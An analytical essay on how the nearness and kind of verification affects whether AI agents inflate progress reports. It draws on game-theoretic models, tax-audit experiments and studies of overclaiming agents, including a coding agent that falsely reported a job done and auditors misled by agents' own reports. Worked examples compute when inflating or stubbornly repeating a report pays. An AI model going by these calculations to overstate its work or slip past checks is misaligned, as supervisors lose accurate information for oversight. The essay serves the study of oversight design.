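# How the nearness of verification affects the honesty of an AI agent's progress reports

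## Progress reports, the truth and the distance to a check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It plans, runs software tools, reads the results and continues, sometimes for many hours. People who give an agent a long task rarely watch it work. They read its progress reports, which are short statements of what it has done and what remains, to decide whether to let it continue, step in or accept the result. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person may keep the authority to stop an agent but lack the information needed to use that authority.

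A person or program usually checks an agent's progress reports against its work eventually. An agent that expects its work to be tested within the hour might report differently from one whose work nobody will open for a month, and it would be useful to know whether and why this happens. Economists have modelled the same arrangement with people and firms doing the reporting. The closest human record comes from financial analysts, who revise their profit forecasts several times before a company announces the real figure.

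The agent is the AI system or, in the economic models, the person or firm that does the task and reports on it. The supervisor receives the reports and can order a check, which is any comparison of a report with the true state of the work. An audit is a planned check.

### Forty modules in five sessions

Suppose an agent must convert 40 software modules from an old programming language to a new one, working in five sessions and reporting after each. Real systems run this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a setup in which one agent broke a product specification into a task list and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving written artifacts to carry context between sessions.

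True progress after session t is x(t), and the progress the agent reports is r(t). The report gap, r(t) − x(t), is positive when the agent overstates its progress and negative when it understates it. The distance to the check is the number of reports still to come before the next check, and it is zero if the supervisor checks the current report immediately. The plan is to complete eight modules a session, but the work starts slowly. The supervisor has scheduled one audit, directly after the fifth report, and the agent always reports the planned progress.

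| Session | True progress x(t) | Reported progress r(t) | Report gap | Distance to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 | 32 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 40 | 3 | 0 |

The gap rises to five modules and falls back to three, although the agent follows a single rule throughout and that rule does not depend on the audit. As a percentage of the work done, the overstatement falls at every step, from 60% after the first session to 8% after the last. Plotting only the percentages would make the agent seem to grow more honest as the audit approaches.

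Measuring any gap between the report and x(t) requires a value of x(t) that does not depend on the report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) obtained one by replaying each conversation in a fresh copy of the software environment and recording the task's stage before they looked at the model's own answer.

### What a near check can mean

In the simplest sense, a check is near when few reports remain before it. The distance in the table is the number of remaining reports, which an agent can count if it knows the schedule.

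A check can also be near in the sense of being likely. Suppose the supervisor replaces the fixed audit with a one-in-five chance of a check after each report. On a long task, the average distance to a check is then (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 reports, the same as for the first report under the fixed audit. But this average stays at four after every report, so early reports are no farther from a check, on average, than later ones. The probability may also depend on what the agent writes, which gives a rational agent a reason to suppress information, according to *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

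A check can be prompt and certain to happen but still not test the agent's claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done. The tests immediately checked the code, but not whether the job was finished. The agent had created the branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy.

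Progress claims can also escape checking because the state they describe soon changes. After session three, the agent reports 24 modules when 19 exist. By the end of session four there are 28, so a supervisor who counts only the modules then finds no trace of the overstatement. Checking the third report requires dated logs or something like them. The audit after session five, if it only counts modules, tests only the fifth report.

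Finally, a check may be near or far in its consequences. Something has to follow from it while the agent still cares. A machine can "care" in this sense without having feelings, if the prospect changes what it does or the result later changes it through training. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a supervising agent, which updated a trust score after every attempt. A separate auditor looked for deception only after the whole run was over, so its verdict could not affect that run, although the supervisor's reactions could affect the next exchange. Even an immediate check may not reward candour. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), every proposal from a language model received exact feedback at once, but the models' stated confidence was still inflated. The inflation may well have been sincere, but either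 way the procedure selected good proposals rather than accurate reports.

Economists discount delayed consequences. They multiply a consequence one period away by a factor δ between 0 and 1, a consequence two periods away by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 for misstating the first report, imposed at the audit four reports later, weighs 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 when the agent writes that report. With δ = 0.5, it weighs about 0.6. If the agent's session ends and nothing passes to its successor, δ is effectively zero, and the timing of the audit makes no difference.

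### Where a gap comes from

Let b(t) be the agent's own belief about its progress. The gap then splits in two:

r(t) − x(t) = [b(t) − x(t)] + [r(t) − b(t)]

*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015), which models human project managers, uses "error" for misjudging the status, "bias" for slanting the status one perceives, and "distortion" for the two together. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Suppose that after session three the agent has correctly converted 19 modules but believes it has converted 21, because two more compile but will fail on inputs that nobody has tried yet. If it reports 24, the distortion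 is five modules, two from error and three from bias.

Honest error tends to be larger early on, when less is known. At that point, few modules have been run against the full test suite, and the agent has not yet found out which ones depend on each other.

A gap can also open when no report arrives. The supervisor then relies on the previous report or on the plan, and one who assumes the plan was met after session three will believe that 24 modules are done, even though nobody has written anything false. Some AI agents often fail to report: four of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues ran on a full set of customer-service tasks supplied the required progress tag at about a tenth of the due points or fewer. In an omission, by contrast, the agent does report and states nothing false, but leaves out a shortfall it knows about, as in "Session three complete, login modules now pass their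 tests". Xiao and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both restrict their definitions to explicit statements, so their tests do not detect omissions.

A misreport contradicts the agent's own records. An overclaim is a misreport that states more work or success than there was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination because researchers judge hallucination against the input or general knowledge, while the agent already has the records that refute an overclaim.

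Checking a report against the agent's records is practical, but it is a looser test of honesty than checking it against what the agent believed. Xiao and colleagues imagine an agent with a failed test in its log. Just before reporting, it writes in its reasoning that the suite did not pass, then reports that all tests passed. They count this as dishonest, assuming that the written reasoning reflects the model's judgment. Without that reasoning, they judge the same log and report "inconclusive", because the software around the model may have dropped the failed result from the model's memory, and the model may have faithfully reported a mistaken judgment. Any count of overclaims based on logs alone may therefore include some sincere ones.

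The distance to a check matters only for misreports driven by incentives, as when an agent reports 24 instead of 19 because it gains something by giving the higher number. People often misreport for this reason too. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, cites research that found software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is optimistic more than twice as often as pessimistic. On those figures, at least four in ten reports are more optimistic than their writers' own views.

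### Gaps that shrink by themselves

Reports that become more accurate shortly before an audit don't show that an agent lies when lying is safe, for several reasons, one of them arithmetic. An agent can't report more than 40 modules out of 40, so it can overclaim by at most 40 − x(t), which is 35 modules after the first session and 3 after the last. An agent that claimed completion every time would show a gap shrinking from 35 to 3 without having become more truthful.

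Honest forecasters can also stay optimistic until late and then cut their figures sharply. In *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost* (Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues, 2011), 28 teams of six students, all with at least three years' work experience, built a simulated warehouse over about twenty rounds and forecast their final profit in each. They had no outside party to impress, and the researchers saw no motive to inflate the forecasts. The initial forecasts averaged £97,000, but the profits averaged less than £25,000. Seven teams came close to their forecast or beat it. Another seven lowered their figures steadily but were still too hopeful at the end. Eleven hardly changed their forecasts until late in the simulation and then cut them sharply, in one case two rounds before the finish. The other three stopped reporting once they saw how badly they would miss. Interviews suggest that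 the eleven teams that cut late had gone on believing in their plans, despite receiving a progress report from the tutors every round, though to an outsider they would seem to have been hiding bad news for as long as they could. These were forecasts of a final result, however, and a count of finished modules leaves less room for hope.

Expectations can also fall when no work is being done. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* followed 625 students waiting for exam grades and found that their expectations often drifted before the news came, mostly downwards, as people braced for disappointment. Language models may not share this habit, but it makes human forecasts that fall as the announcement nears harder to interpret. To attribute a shrinking gap to the check, an experiment would have to vary only how near the check is, while holding the work and the agent's knowledge fixed.

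### Cheap talk, equilibrium and reputation

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A progress report that no one is expected to check fits this definition well. Whether such a report is worthless depends on what the agent wants.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that can offer an applicant, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, so her words carry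 no information. Rayco then does best to ignore them and give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. An agent that gains whenever its supervisor believes the work is on schedule is in the same position as Sally in the second case.

A supervisor who deals with an agent repeatedly can learn what sort of agent it is. The standard account of such learning is Bayesian updating, in which one shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis made the observation more likely. Suppose a supervisor thinks the agent is equally likely to be one that always reports the truth or one that always reports the plan, and puts the chance that work is on plan after one session at 40%. The agent reports 8 modules, the planned number. A truthful agent would report that 40% of the time and a plan-reciter always would,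 so the probability that the agent is truthful drops from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. If a check then finds 5 modules, the probability drops to zero. If the check finds 8, it returns only to 0.5, since both kinds of agent would have reported 8 when 8 was true. A report of 5 would have shown that the agent was truthful without any check, because a plan-reciter would have reported 8.

In this example, the agent's reputation for honesty changes. This reputation is the supervisor's belief that the agent reports truthfully even when lying would benefit it. The same report of 5 may well hurt the agent's reputation for ability, which is the belief that it is competent or well informed.

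*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists random audits with penalties as one source of lying costs. In its model, a sender whose true type is t and who claims to be t′ loses k·C(t′, t), where each further step from the truth adds a larger loss than the last and k scales the total. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as k grows very large, the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, nearly every sender overstates and bears the resulting loss, while the receiver expects this, discounts the claims and is not systematically fooled. The highest types cluster on the highest claims, which makes those claims the least informative.

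A gap between reported and actual progress doesn't prove that anyone is deceived. A supervisor who has learned that reports at this stage overstate progress by five modules will read 24 as 19. This discounting hurts an agent that honestly reports 19, because the supervisor will read that as 14.

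## When an inflated progress report pays

An inflated report can benefit an agent as soon as the supervisor reads it, for example because the supervisor lets the agent continue. Any loss comes later, when a check exposes the report. Inflation pays if the gain exceeds the expected loss:

b > δᵈ · p · (1 − q(d)) · L

The gain is b, L is the loss if the check exposes the report, d is the distance to the check, and δ is the discount factor per report. The probability that the work catches up with the claim before the check is q(d). If it doesn't catch up, p is the probability that the check finds the false report and traces it. The inequality is a simple illustration rather than a published model, and its numbers are hypothetical.

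Let b = 1, L = 5, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. Suppose also that the work has a one-in-five chance of catching up in each session, so 1 − q(d) = 0.8ᵈ. The expected loss is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.9ᵈ × 0.8ᵈ = 3 × 0.72ᵈ.

| Distance d | Expected loss | With no discounting | With no catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 2.19 |
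| 4 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.77 |

In the five-session task with one audit after the last report, the agent writes its first report at a distance of four. The agent gains 1 by inflating that report and loses 0.81 on average, so it benefits overall. It would lose more than it gains by inflating any of the other four.

An agent that didn't discount would have no reason to inflate any of the five reports, because the expected loss would stay above 1 until the distance reached five. If the agent discounted but the work never caught up, inflating a report would become worthwhile only at a distance of eleven. Catching up lowers the expected loss more than discounting does here only because 0.8 is smaller than 0.9, and a trained model may not discount at all.

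Inflating the report becomes the agent's better choice once d exceeds ln(pL/b) / −ln(0.72), which is about 3.3 with these numbers. Because of the logarithm, raising the penalty L only slowly extends the range of distances at which honesty is better. Doubling L from 5 to 10 moves the first distance at which inflation is better from four to six. If L is 5 and p is below 0.2, the expected loss is less than 1 even at distance zero, so moving the check closer cannot make honesty the better choice.

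Published models of auditing often have no term for delay. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), an agent that falsely claims to be of type k receives the payment for that type, minus the audit probability times the penalty. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for language-model agents. If false and honest reports take the same effort to write, it implies that misreporting stops benefiting the agent when the detection probability reaches V/(V + L), where V is the gain from an accepted lie and L is the loss from a detected one. With V = 1 and L = 5, that is one in six. Under the inequality above, the threshold at distance zero is one in five, because the agent keeps its gain even when the check exposes the lie. That seems the better assumption for progress reports, since the supervisor has already let the agent carry on by the time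 of the check.

The gain also depends on how far behind the agent is. Das and colleagues prove that any audit policy in their model creates a cut-off. The best available lie gives every agent the same payoff, so agents lie if their true type would give them less than that and tell the truth if it would give them more. Likewise, an agent that is on schedule gains nothing by inflating its progress. One so far behind that it would get 2 instead of 1 by inflating would do so at any distance of two or more.

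### Catching up and tracing

If an agent inflates a progress report and its work then catches up with the claim before the audit, a supervisor who only counts modules will not detect the inflation, but one who reads dated logs will. Such logs set q(d) to zero in the formula, which makes honesty the better choice for all five reports without moving the audit.

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for systems that run agents' tool calls, which could use progress reports to decide, for instance, what to keep in memory. A script can report that it is 90% done while leaving its heaviest work until last, and the system can't detect this until the call returns. It can then see how long the whole call took, so the false report shows even if the script finished the work. The system deducts credit from the session for the false report, and a session that runs out of credit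 loses the benefit of reporting. In a preliminary simulation, sessions that sent false reports held 6% more memory as a result, and the deductions took back part of that gain.

Tracing a fault also depends on what the auditor reads. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor had to name the link where a fault had entered a chain of AI agents. When the chain consisted of GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the auditor was right in 63.9% of episodes when it read the raw documentation, but in only 26.0% when it read the agents' own filed reports. Always accusing the same link would have been right 20% of the time.

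The auditor that read the reports nearly always chose a link that an agent had proposed. When no agent had proposed the true link, the auditor's accuracy fell to 4.1%, compared with 60.3% from the raw documentation. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, overall accuracy was about 63% from either source, because the agents proposed the true link much more often. But when none of them did, the auditor found it from the reports only 8.7% of the time.

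The two GPT-4.1 Mini figures give a rough sense of scale, although they come from finding the origin of a fault, which is a different task from catching an inflated report. In the example, inflation starts to benefit the agent at a distance of four if p = 0.639, but at a distance of one if p = 0.26, so in the second case the audit protects only the report directly before it.

Some checks cover only the finished work. The supervisor runs the complete program and accepts or rejects it without opening the earlier reports. Then p is zero for every interim report, and so is the expected loss, whether the check is one report away or a hundred. A poor final result may bring a large penalty, but an agent that reported honestly would receive the same one. Moving such a check closer therefore gives the agent no new reason to report accurately. Likewise, *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* found that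 selecting proposals by their results did not carry accurate reporting over to later proposals.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove a related result about agencies that allocate resources, such as housing, based partly on what applicants say about themselves. Without audits, applicants have an incentive to lie unless the agency's scoring rule ignores the self-reported information. A supervisor who checks only the finished work could likewise ignore interim reports when deciding whether to continue. This would reduce the gain b to zero, but it would also make the reports useless for that decision.

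### When admitting a shortfall is costly

So far, an honest agent loses only the gain it could have had from inflating its report. But many supervisors react badly to bad news, and they may react worse when little time remains to fix the problem. Let h(d) be what the agent loses by admitting that it is behind. The agent then benefits from inflating its report when b + h(d) exceeds the expected loss from being caught.

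Suppose an admission right before the check lowers the agent's payoff by 3, and each additional report still to come halves this loss because the agent has more time to recover. The other numbers stay the same.

| Distance d | Cost of admitting the shortfall | Expected loss from inflating | Net gain from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.19 |
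| 1 | 1.50 | 2.16 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The agent now does better by inflating its report at every distance from the check, and it gains the most just before the check. It is certain to lose 3 if it admits the shortfall, but has a 40% chance of losing nothing if it hides it. As the check approaches, the risk of exposure grows, but the loss from admitting the shortfall grows faster.

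To make honesty the agent's better option in the last report, the supervisor would have to raise the penalty L above 6.7, while a penalty above 1.7 would be enough if admissions went unpunished. The supervisor could instead stop punishing admissions that arrive before the check, which would restore the original pattern, in which only the first of the five reports is worth inflating. But if agents can admit any shortfall at the last moment without penalty, they may inflate their earlier reports and correct them just before the check, so the supervisor would still need dated logs to hold them accountable for those reports.

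### Whether language models follow these incentives

The formula describes an incentive, but a language model doesn't necessarily act on it. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models read how an audit would work and then chose from a menu of truthful and untruthful reports. When the menu stated each report's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the report with the highest one. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out from the audit policy alone that it had the highest expected payoff. An agent may therefore miss an incentive to be honest that its supervisor has built, and presumably it may also miss an incentive to lie.

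In the formula, p and L are also interchangeable, so a 60% chance of losing 5 deters as much as a 6% chance of losing 50. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models against a reward model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. Models can learn to raise such scores without giving better answers. The researchers audited a random share of the answers during training. An audited answer received its score from a more reliable reward model, minus a fine if the original score had been too high.

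In one experiment that held the expected fine constant, raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% increased the rate at which independent judge models preferred the trained model's answers by about four percentage points. Rare audits with heavy fines barely did better than no audits. The experiment measured the quality of answers, not the honesty of progress reports, but it gives reason to doubt that a supervisor can make up for infrequent checks with severe penalties.

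Neither experiment varied how long a model had to wait for a check. Experiments with people have done so.

### Waiting for a tax audit

If people discount future losses, they should cheat more when the punishment is further away. But waiting for a possible punishment may itself be unpleasant, and an honest report avoids the wait. This would add a loss to the formula that grows with distance. If the work cannot catch up with the inflated report, a loss of 0.3 for each report spent waiting would be enough to offset the discounting in the example.

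*Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012) tested the two ideas against each other. At the University of Trento, 52 students each earned €20 by solving crosswords and owed €6 of it in tax. Each student put the amount they chose to pay in an envelope. A die roll gave each envelope a one-in-six chance of an audit, and anyone caught underpaying would owe the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. For 25 students, an experimenter rolled the die as they left the room. The other 27 had to come back three weeks later to find out whether they would be audited. Both groups knew their procedure before they paid.

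In the immediate group, 7 of 25 students (28%) paid in full, compared with 16 of 27 (59%) in the delayed group. Among students who underpaid, the median payment was €0 in the immediate group and €4 in the delayed group. Discounting would have produced the opposite result. No one could add money to an envelope during the three weeks, so catching up doesn't explain the difference either.

Students in both groups stood to gain by cheating. Each euro they withheld saved them €1 and carried a one-in-six chance of losing €3, for an average cost of €0.50. By the simple formula, every student should have underpaid, however near or distant the audit was. Muehlbacher and colleagues think the students who paid anyway were avoiding three weeks of dread. They also note that announcing the exact date may have made the audit more prominent than it is for ordinary taxpayers.

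*Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions* (Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler, 2016) found an effect in the same direction in a larger experiment with a much shorter delay. In it, 126 students in Vienna filed taxes in 22 rounds. In each round they owed 900 of their 3,000 units of income, with a stated audit probability of about 15%. Anyone caught evading had to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of the same amount. Some students learned after every round whether they had been audited, and the others learned only after the last round, minutes later. The students with delayed feedback paid 69.5% of the tax they owed, and those with immediate feedback paid 50.6%.

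The difference grew over the rounds, mainly because compliance fell among students with immediate feedback. Kogler and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to a small probability when they have only read about it, and too little when they learn it from experience. Students with immediate feedback saw many rounds pass without an audit. They rated the chance of detection at 3.2 on a nine-point scale, against 4.2 for those who had to wait, although both groups had read the same figure. Discounting can hardly have mattered, because all students were paid at the end of the session, and three weeks of dread cannot explain the difference either.

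Another possibility is that the audits reduced compliance. In many laboratory studies, people pay less tax immediately after an audit, perhaps because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. However, *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) shows that this dip can disappear once the analysis accounts for the limits on what people can pay. Leaving out the rounds just after audits made little difference to Kogler and colleagues' result, with compliance at 68.9% under delayed feedback and 53.3% under immediate feedback.

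Kogler later presented two more studies in which delayed feedback again raised compliance considerably. Participants who had to wait for feedback also took longer to decide and looked more often at the audit probability and the fine, according to the talk's abstract, CNRS's *Delayed Feedback on Tax Audits* (2023).

Delayed feedback had drawbacks in the Vienna experiment. Students who received it considered the tax authorities less fair, at 4.7 against 6.4 on the nine-point scale, and were somewhat more accepting of tax cheating in general. Their compliance might also have dropped once they learned how few audits there had been, but the experiment ended at that point. WU Vienna's *Timing is Everything* outlines a test with 300 people, some of whom would get their feedback halfway through, but the university lists the project as not yet begun.

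If the explanation based on experience is right, it could matter for AI agents whether or not they feel dread. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could learn from them how rarely anyone checks its reports, which it could not learn from the audit policy alone.

### Delaying the verdict and delaying the punishment

The tax studies delayed the news of an audit. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, separately varied when people learned whether they had been caught and when they were punished. In a Harvard laboratory, 296 people tried to guess which card a computer had drawn from a deck of 32. Four times, they could cheat by looking at the card first, which raised their expected payoff for the round from about 4.2 to 10 units before any penalty. Each time they cheated, they had a 25% chance of being caught, fined 10 units and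 suspended for a round. Cheating could also reduce a donation to charity.

| News of detection | Punishment | Share of opportunities in which people cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| Same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

Cheating rose and then fell as the punishment moved from one round away to five. It would have risen steadily if discounting were the main influence and fallen steadily if dread were, and Buckenmaier and colleagues acknowledge that neither theory accounts for the result. The evidence for the rise and fall is strongest for the group that got its news at once and its punishment three rounds later. The other middle group differed from the two extremes only at the 10% significance level.

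Other experiments have found no effect of timing. In *Deterrence*, a laboratory study from the 1980s with male college students, the certainty and severity of actual punishment had substantial effects, but its swiftness did not. Bortolotti (2022) delayed the gains from cheating instead of the punishment and found that people cheated just as much. A delay between learning private information and reporting it also made no difference.

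These experiments test only the discounting part of the formula. The researchers varied when news or punishment arrived, but participants had no chance to make a false report true before the check, and a longer delay did not make the lie harder to trace. The results give little support to the idea that discounting alone makes distant checks ineffective, at least over minutes or weeks. They don't show whether people or AI agents would inflate a report if a distant check gave them time to catch up.

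Field evidence concerns how people behave after a punishment, rather than whether the prospect of one deters them. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speeding tickets from automatic cameras in a Czech town near Prague. Administrative problems had delayed some tickets by up to three months, and the researchers later had the town send others quickly or slowly at random. Drivers who received a ticket became 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and the delay had no detectable effect on this drop. Economists and criminologists surveyed by the researchers had expected swift tickets to work better.

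Sending a ticket four or more weeks after the offence did reduce the share of drivers who paid on time, by 7% to 9%. Dušek and Traxler suggest that a late ticket makes the authority look ineffective, so drivers worry less about what will happen if they ignore it. A supervisor whose checks regularly come late could give agents a similar impression, which would lower the p they expect for later reports. The drivers also kept speeding until their tickets arrived. Similarly, an early check can correct an agent before it writes many more inflated reports, even if the prospect of that check didn't deter it.

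## Reputation for ability: why agents defend their earlier reports

An agent can have a reason to misreport even if it gains nothing from good news and a check is certain. It may want to look competent, because supervisors give more and better work to agents they consider well informed. Such an agent wants its reports to turn out right, which should favour honesty, but after its first report it also has a reason to defend what it has already said.

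Suppose the supervisor of the 40-module conversion asks after session three whether the agent will finish on time, and the agent says yes. During session four, the agent runs into problems that make a late finish more likely. If it now says no, it admits that its first answer was probably wrong, whereas repeating its yes means it may still turn out to have been right.

### Two signals and two reports

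Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, models this choice. A project is either good or bad, with equal probability. The agent is either smart or mediocre, and only the agent knows which. Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The agent receives a first signal, which is a private piece of evidence about the project, and reports "good" or "bad".
2. It receives a second, more accurate signal and reports again.
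3. The supervisor decides whether to invest.
4. The truth about the project comes out, and the supervisor updates the probability that the agent is smart.
5. The agent does a second job, at a wage that depends on this probability.

A smart agent's first signal is right with probability p₀ and its second with probability p₁. A mediocre agent's first signal is no better than a coin toss, and its second is right with probability r, which is above one half but no higher than p₁. The supervisor cannot write a contract that pays for accurate reports, so the agent's only incentive in choosing what to report is its reputation for ability.

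In the equilibria that Li concentrates on, the first report is truthful. A correct first report improves the agent's final reputation whatever it reports later, and a smart agent's first signal is its best guide to what is correct. A mediocre agent's first signal is uninformative, so it has nothing to gain by reporting the opposite. This depends on good and bad projects being equally likely. If most projects were good, smart agents would usually report "good", and mediocre agents would be tempted to report "good" too, whatever their own signals were.

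The second report is more difficult. Suppose one agent in four is smart. A smart agent's first signal is right 80% of the time and its second 95% of the time, while a mediocre agent's are right 50% and 60% of the time. If everyone reports truthfully, a smart agent is right both times with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and a mediocre one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A supervisor who sees two correct reports puts the probability that the agent is smart at (0.25 × 0.76)/(0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.30), or 46%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

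| The two reports | Probability if smart | Probability if mediocre | Supervisor's belief that the agent is smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 0.76 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Wrong, then right | 0.19 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Right, then wrong | 0.04 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2% |

A mediocre agent may receive a second signal that contradicts its first report. The second signal has a 60% chance of being right. If the agent follows it, its expected reputation is 0.6 × 17% + 0.4 × 6%, or about 13%. If it repeats its first report, it will probably be wrong both times, but it has a 40% chance of being right both times. Its expected reputation is then about 19%, so it does better by repeating a report it thinks is probably false.

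A smart agent in the same position changes its report because it trusts its second signal more. It puts the probability that this signal is right at 83%, so it expects a reputation of about 15% if it changes its report and 9% if it doesn't.

With these numbers, it is therefore not an equilibrium for every agent to report truthfully. It is also not an equilibrium for mediocre agents always to repeat their first report, because then only smart agents would change theirs, and a mediocre agent could pass for smart by doing the same. If the wage rises in proportion to reputation, Li's formulas imply that mediocre agents with conflicting signals repeat their first report 29% of the time. At that rate, their expected reputation is about 17% whether they repeat the report or change it.

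Mediocre agents repeat their first report more often as smart agents' first signals become more accurate, because a correct first report is then stronger evidence of ability. If smart agents' first signals were right less than about 65% of the time in this example, everyone would report truthfully. Li also gives an extreme case in which only one agent in a thousand is smart. Smart agents' first signals are right 95% of the time and their second signals are always right, while mediocre agents' second signals are right 90% of the time. When a mediocre agent's signals conflict, half the time it still reports the first, which is no better than a coin toss, instead of the more accurate second.

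It also matters whose evidence improves faster. Suppose a smart agent's first signal is right 90% of the time and its second 92%, while a mediocre agent's first is right 50% of the time and its second 80%. When the two signals conflict, the smart agent is only 56% sure of the second, while the mediocre agent is 80% sure. The smart agent is now more tempted to repeat its first report, and the mediocre agent has to do the same, since changing its report would reveal that it is mediocre. The second report then always repeats the first, so the supervisor learns nothing from it. The same happens if neither type's evidence improves between the two reports.

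### When a change of mind signals talent

A supervisor may have to judge an agent before the truth is known, knowing only whether the agent's two reports agree. In the worked case, agreement raises the probability that the agent is smart from 25% to 28%, and a change of mind lowers it to 18%. Li shows that consistency always looks better than a change of mind when the wage rises in proportion to reputation and mediocre agents sometimes repeat their first report even though their evidence contradicts it.

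The result can reverse if most of the reward goes to the agents with the best reputations. Suppose an agent gets no further work unless its reputation ends above 25%, and its wage rises in proportion from there. An agent whose final report is wrong then earns nothing, whether or not its first report was right. Mediocre agents therefore gamble more, repeating their first report 58% of the time when their signals conflict. This is often enough that consistency slightly lowers the probability that an agent is smart, to 24.5%, while a changed report raises it to 26.8%.

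Mediocre agents keep repeating themselves, even though repetition makes them look mediocre, because only an agent that repeats itself can turn out to have been right both times, and that outcome is rewarded most. Li expects rewards like this where a wrong decision would be disastrous, as with wars or financial crises, and expects consistency to count for more in routine work such as short-term demand forecasts.

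A change of mind can signal talent only if agents know how good they are. Li finds that when neither the agent nor its evaluator knows this, consistency always looks better. An AI agent that is a poor judge of its own ability would be in that position.

Agents who revise their reports may also make more mistakes even when everyone reports honestly. In the worked case, if everyone told the truth, second reports that repeated the first would be right 73% of the time, and those that changed it 63%. Li notes that among forecasters of US Treasury bill rates, those who made larger revisions also made larger errors. We would expect the same pattern from honest forecasters if few of them were very good.

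### One report or two

A supervisor can remove the temptation to defend an early report by not asking for one. If the agent reports only once, after its second signal, it truthfully reports that signal, which is its best estimate. But the supervisor then never learns the first signal, which is informative when the agent is smart. Whether this loss matters depends partly on the share of smart agents, as the worked case shows when that share changes and the wage is proportional to reputation.

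| | One agent in four is smart | One agent in two is smart |
|---|---|---|
| How often mediocre agents with conflicting signals repeat their first report | 29% | 5% |
| Probability that the project is good after a single final report of "good" | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Probability that it is good after two successive reports of "good" | 67.8% | 82.6% |

When one agent in four is smart, a single report is better than two for any decision. Two matching reports are less convincing than one, because some matches come from mediocre agents who ignore their evidence. When half the agents are smart, a supervisor who will invest only at 80% certainty could never act on a single report but could act on two.

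More generally, Li finds that sequential reports are better whenever both smart and mediocre agents report truthfully, and that a single final report is better when everyone repeats their first report. If only mediocre agents distort their second report, a single report is better when smart agents are extremely rare, but sequential reports can be better when there are more smart agents or when the supervisor needs to be very sure before acting. This is one argument for judging a forecaster on a single well-timed prediction, but only in some conditions.

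Asking for two reports at the end doesn't combine the advantages of both arrangements, at least when smart agents' evidence improves faster. By then the agent has seen both signals. If they conflict, it can report the second one twice to appear both consistent and accurate, so the supervisor again learns nothing about the first. This happens even where sequential reports would have been fully truthful. An early report is informative because the agent commits to it before seeing the later evidence. For the same reason, a supervisor who asks an agent at the end of a task what it had expected at each stage will learn less than one who has the reports the agent wrote at the time.

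Li notes that a single final report may also fail if the supervisor can't stop agents from volunteering early opinions, since smart agents may want to show that they knew the answer sooner. With three reports, the incentives depend on how fast the evidence improves. Mediocre agents may become more honest in the second report, because a lie there would probably commit them to another in the third. Or they may lie more, because they can still change their minds at the end.

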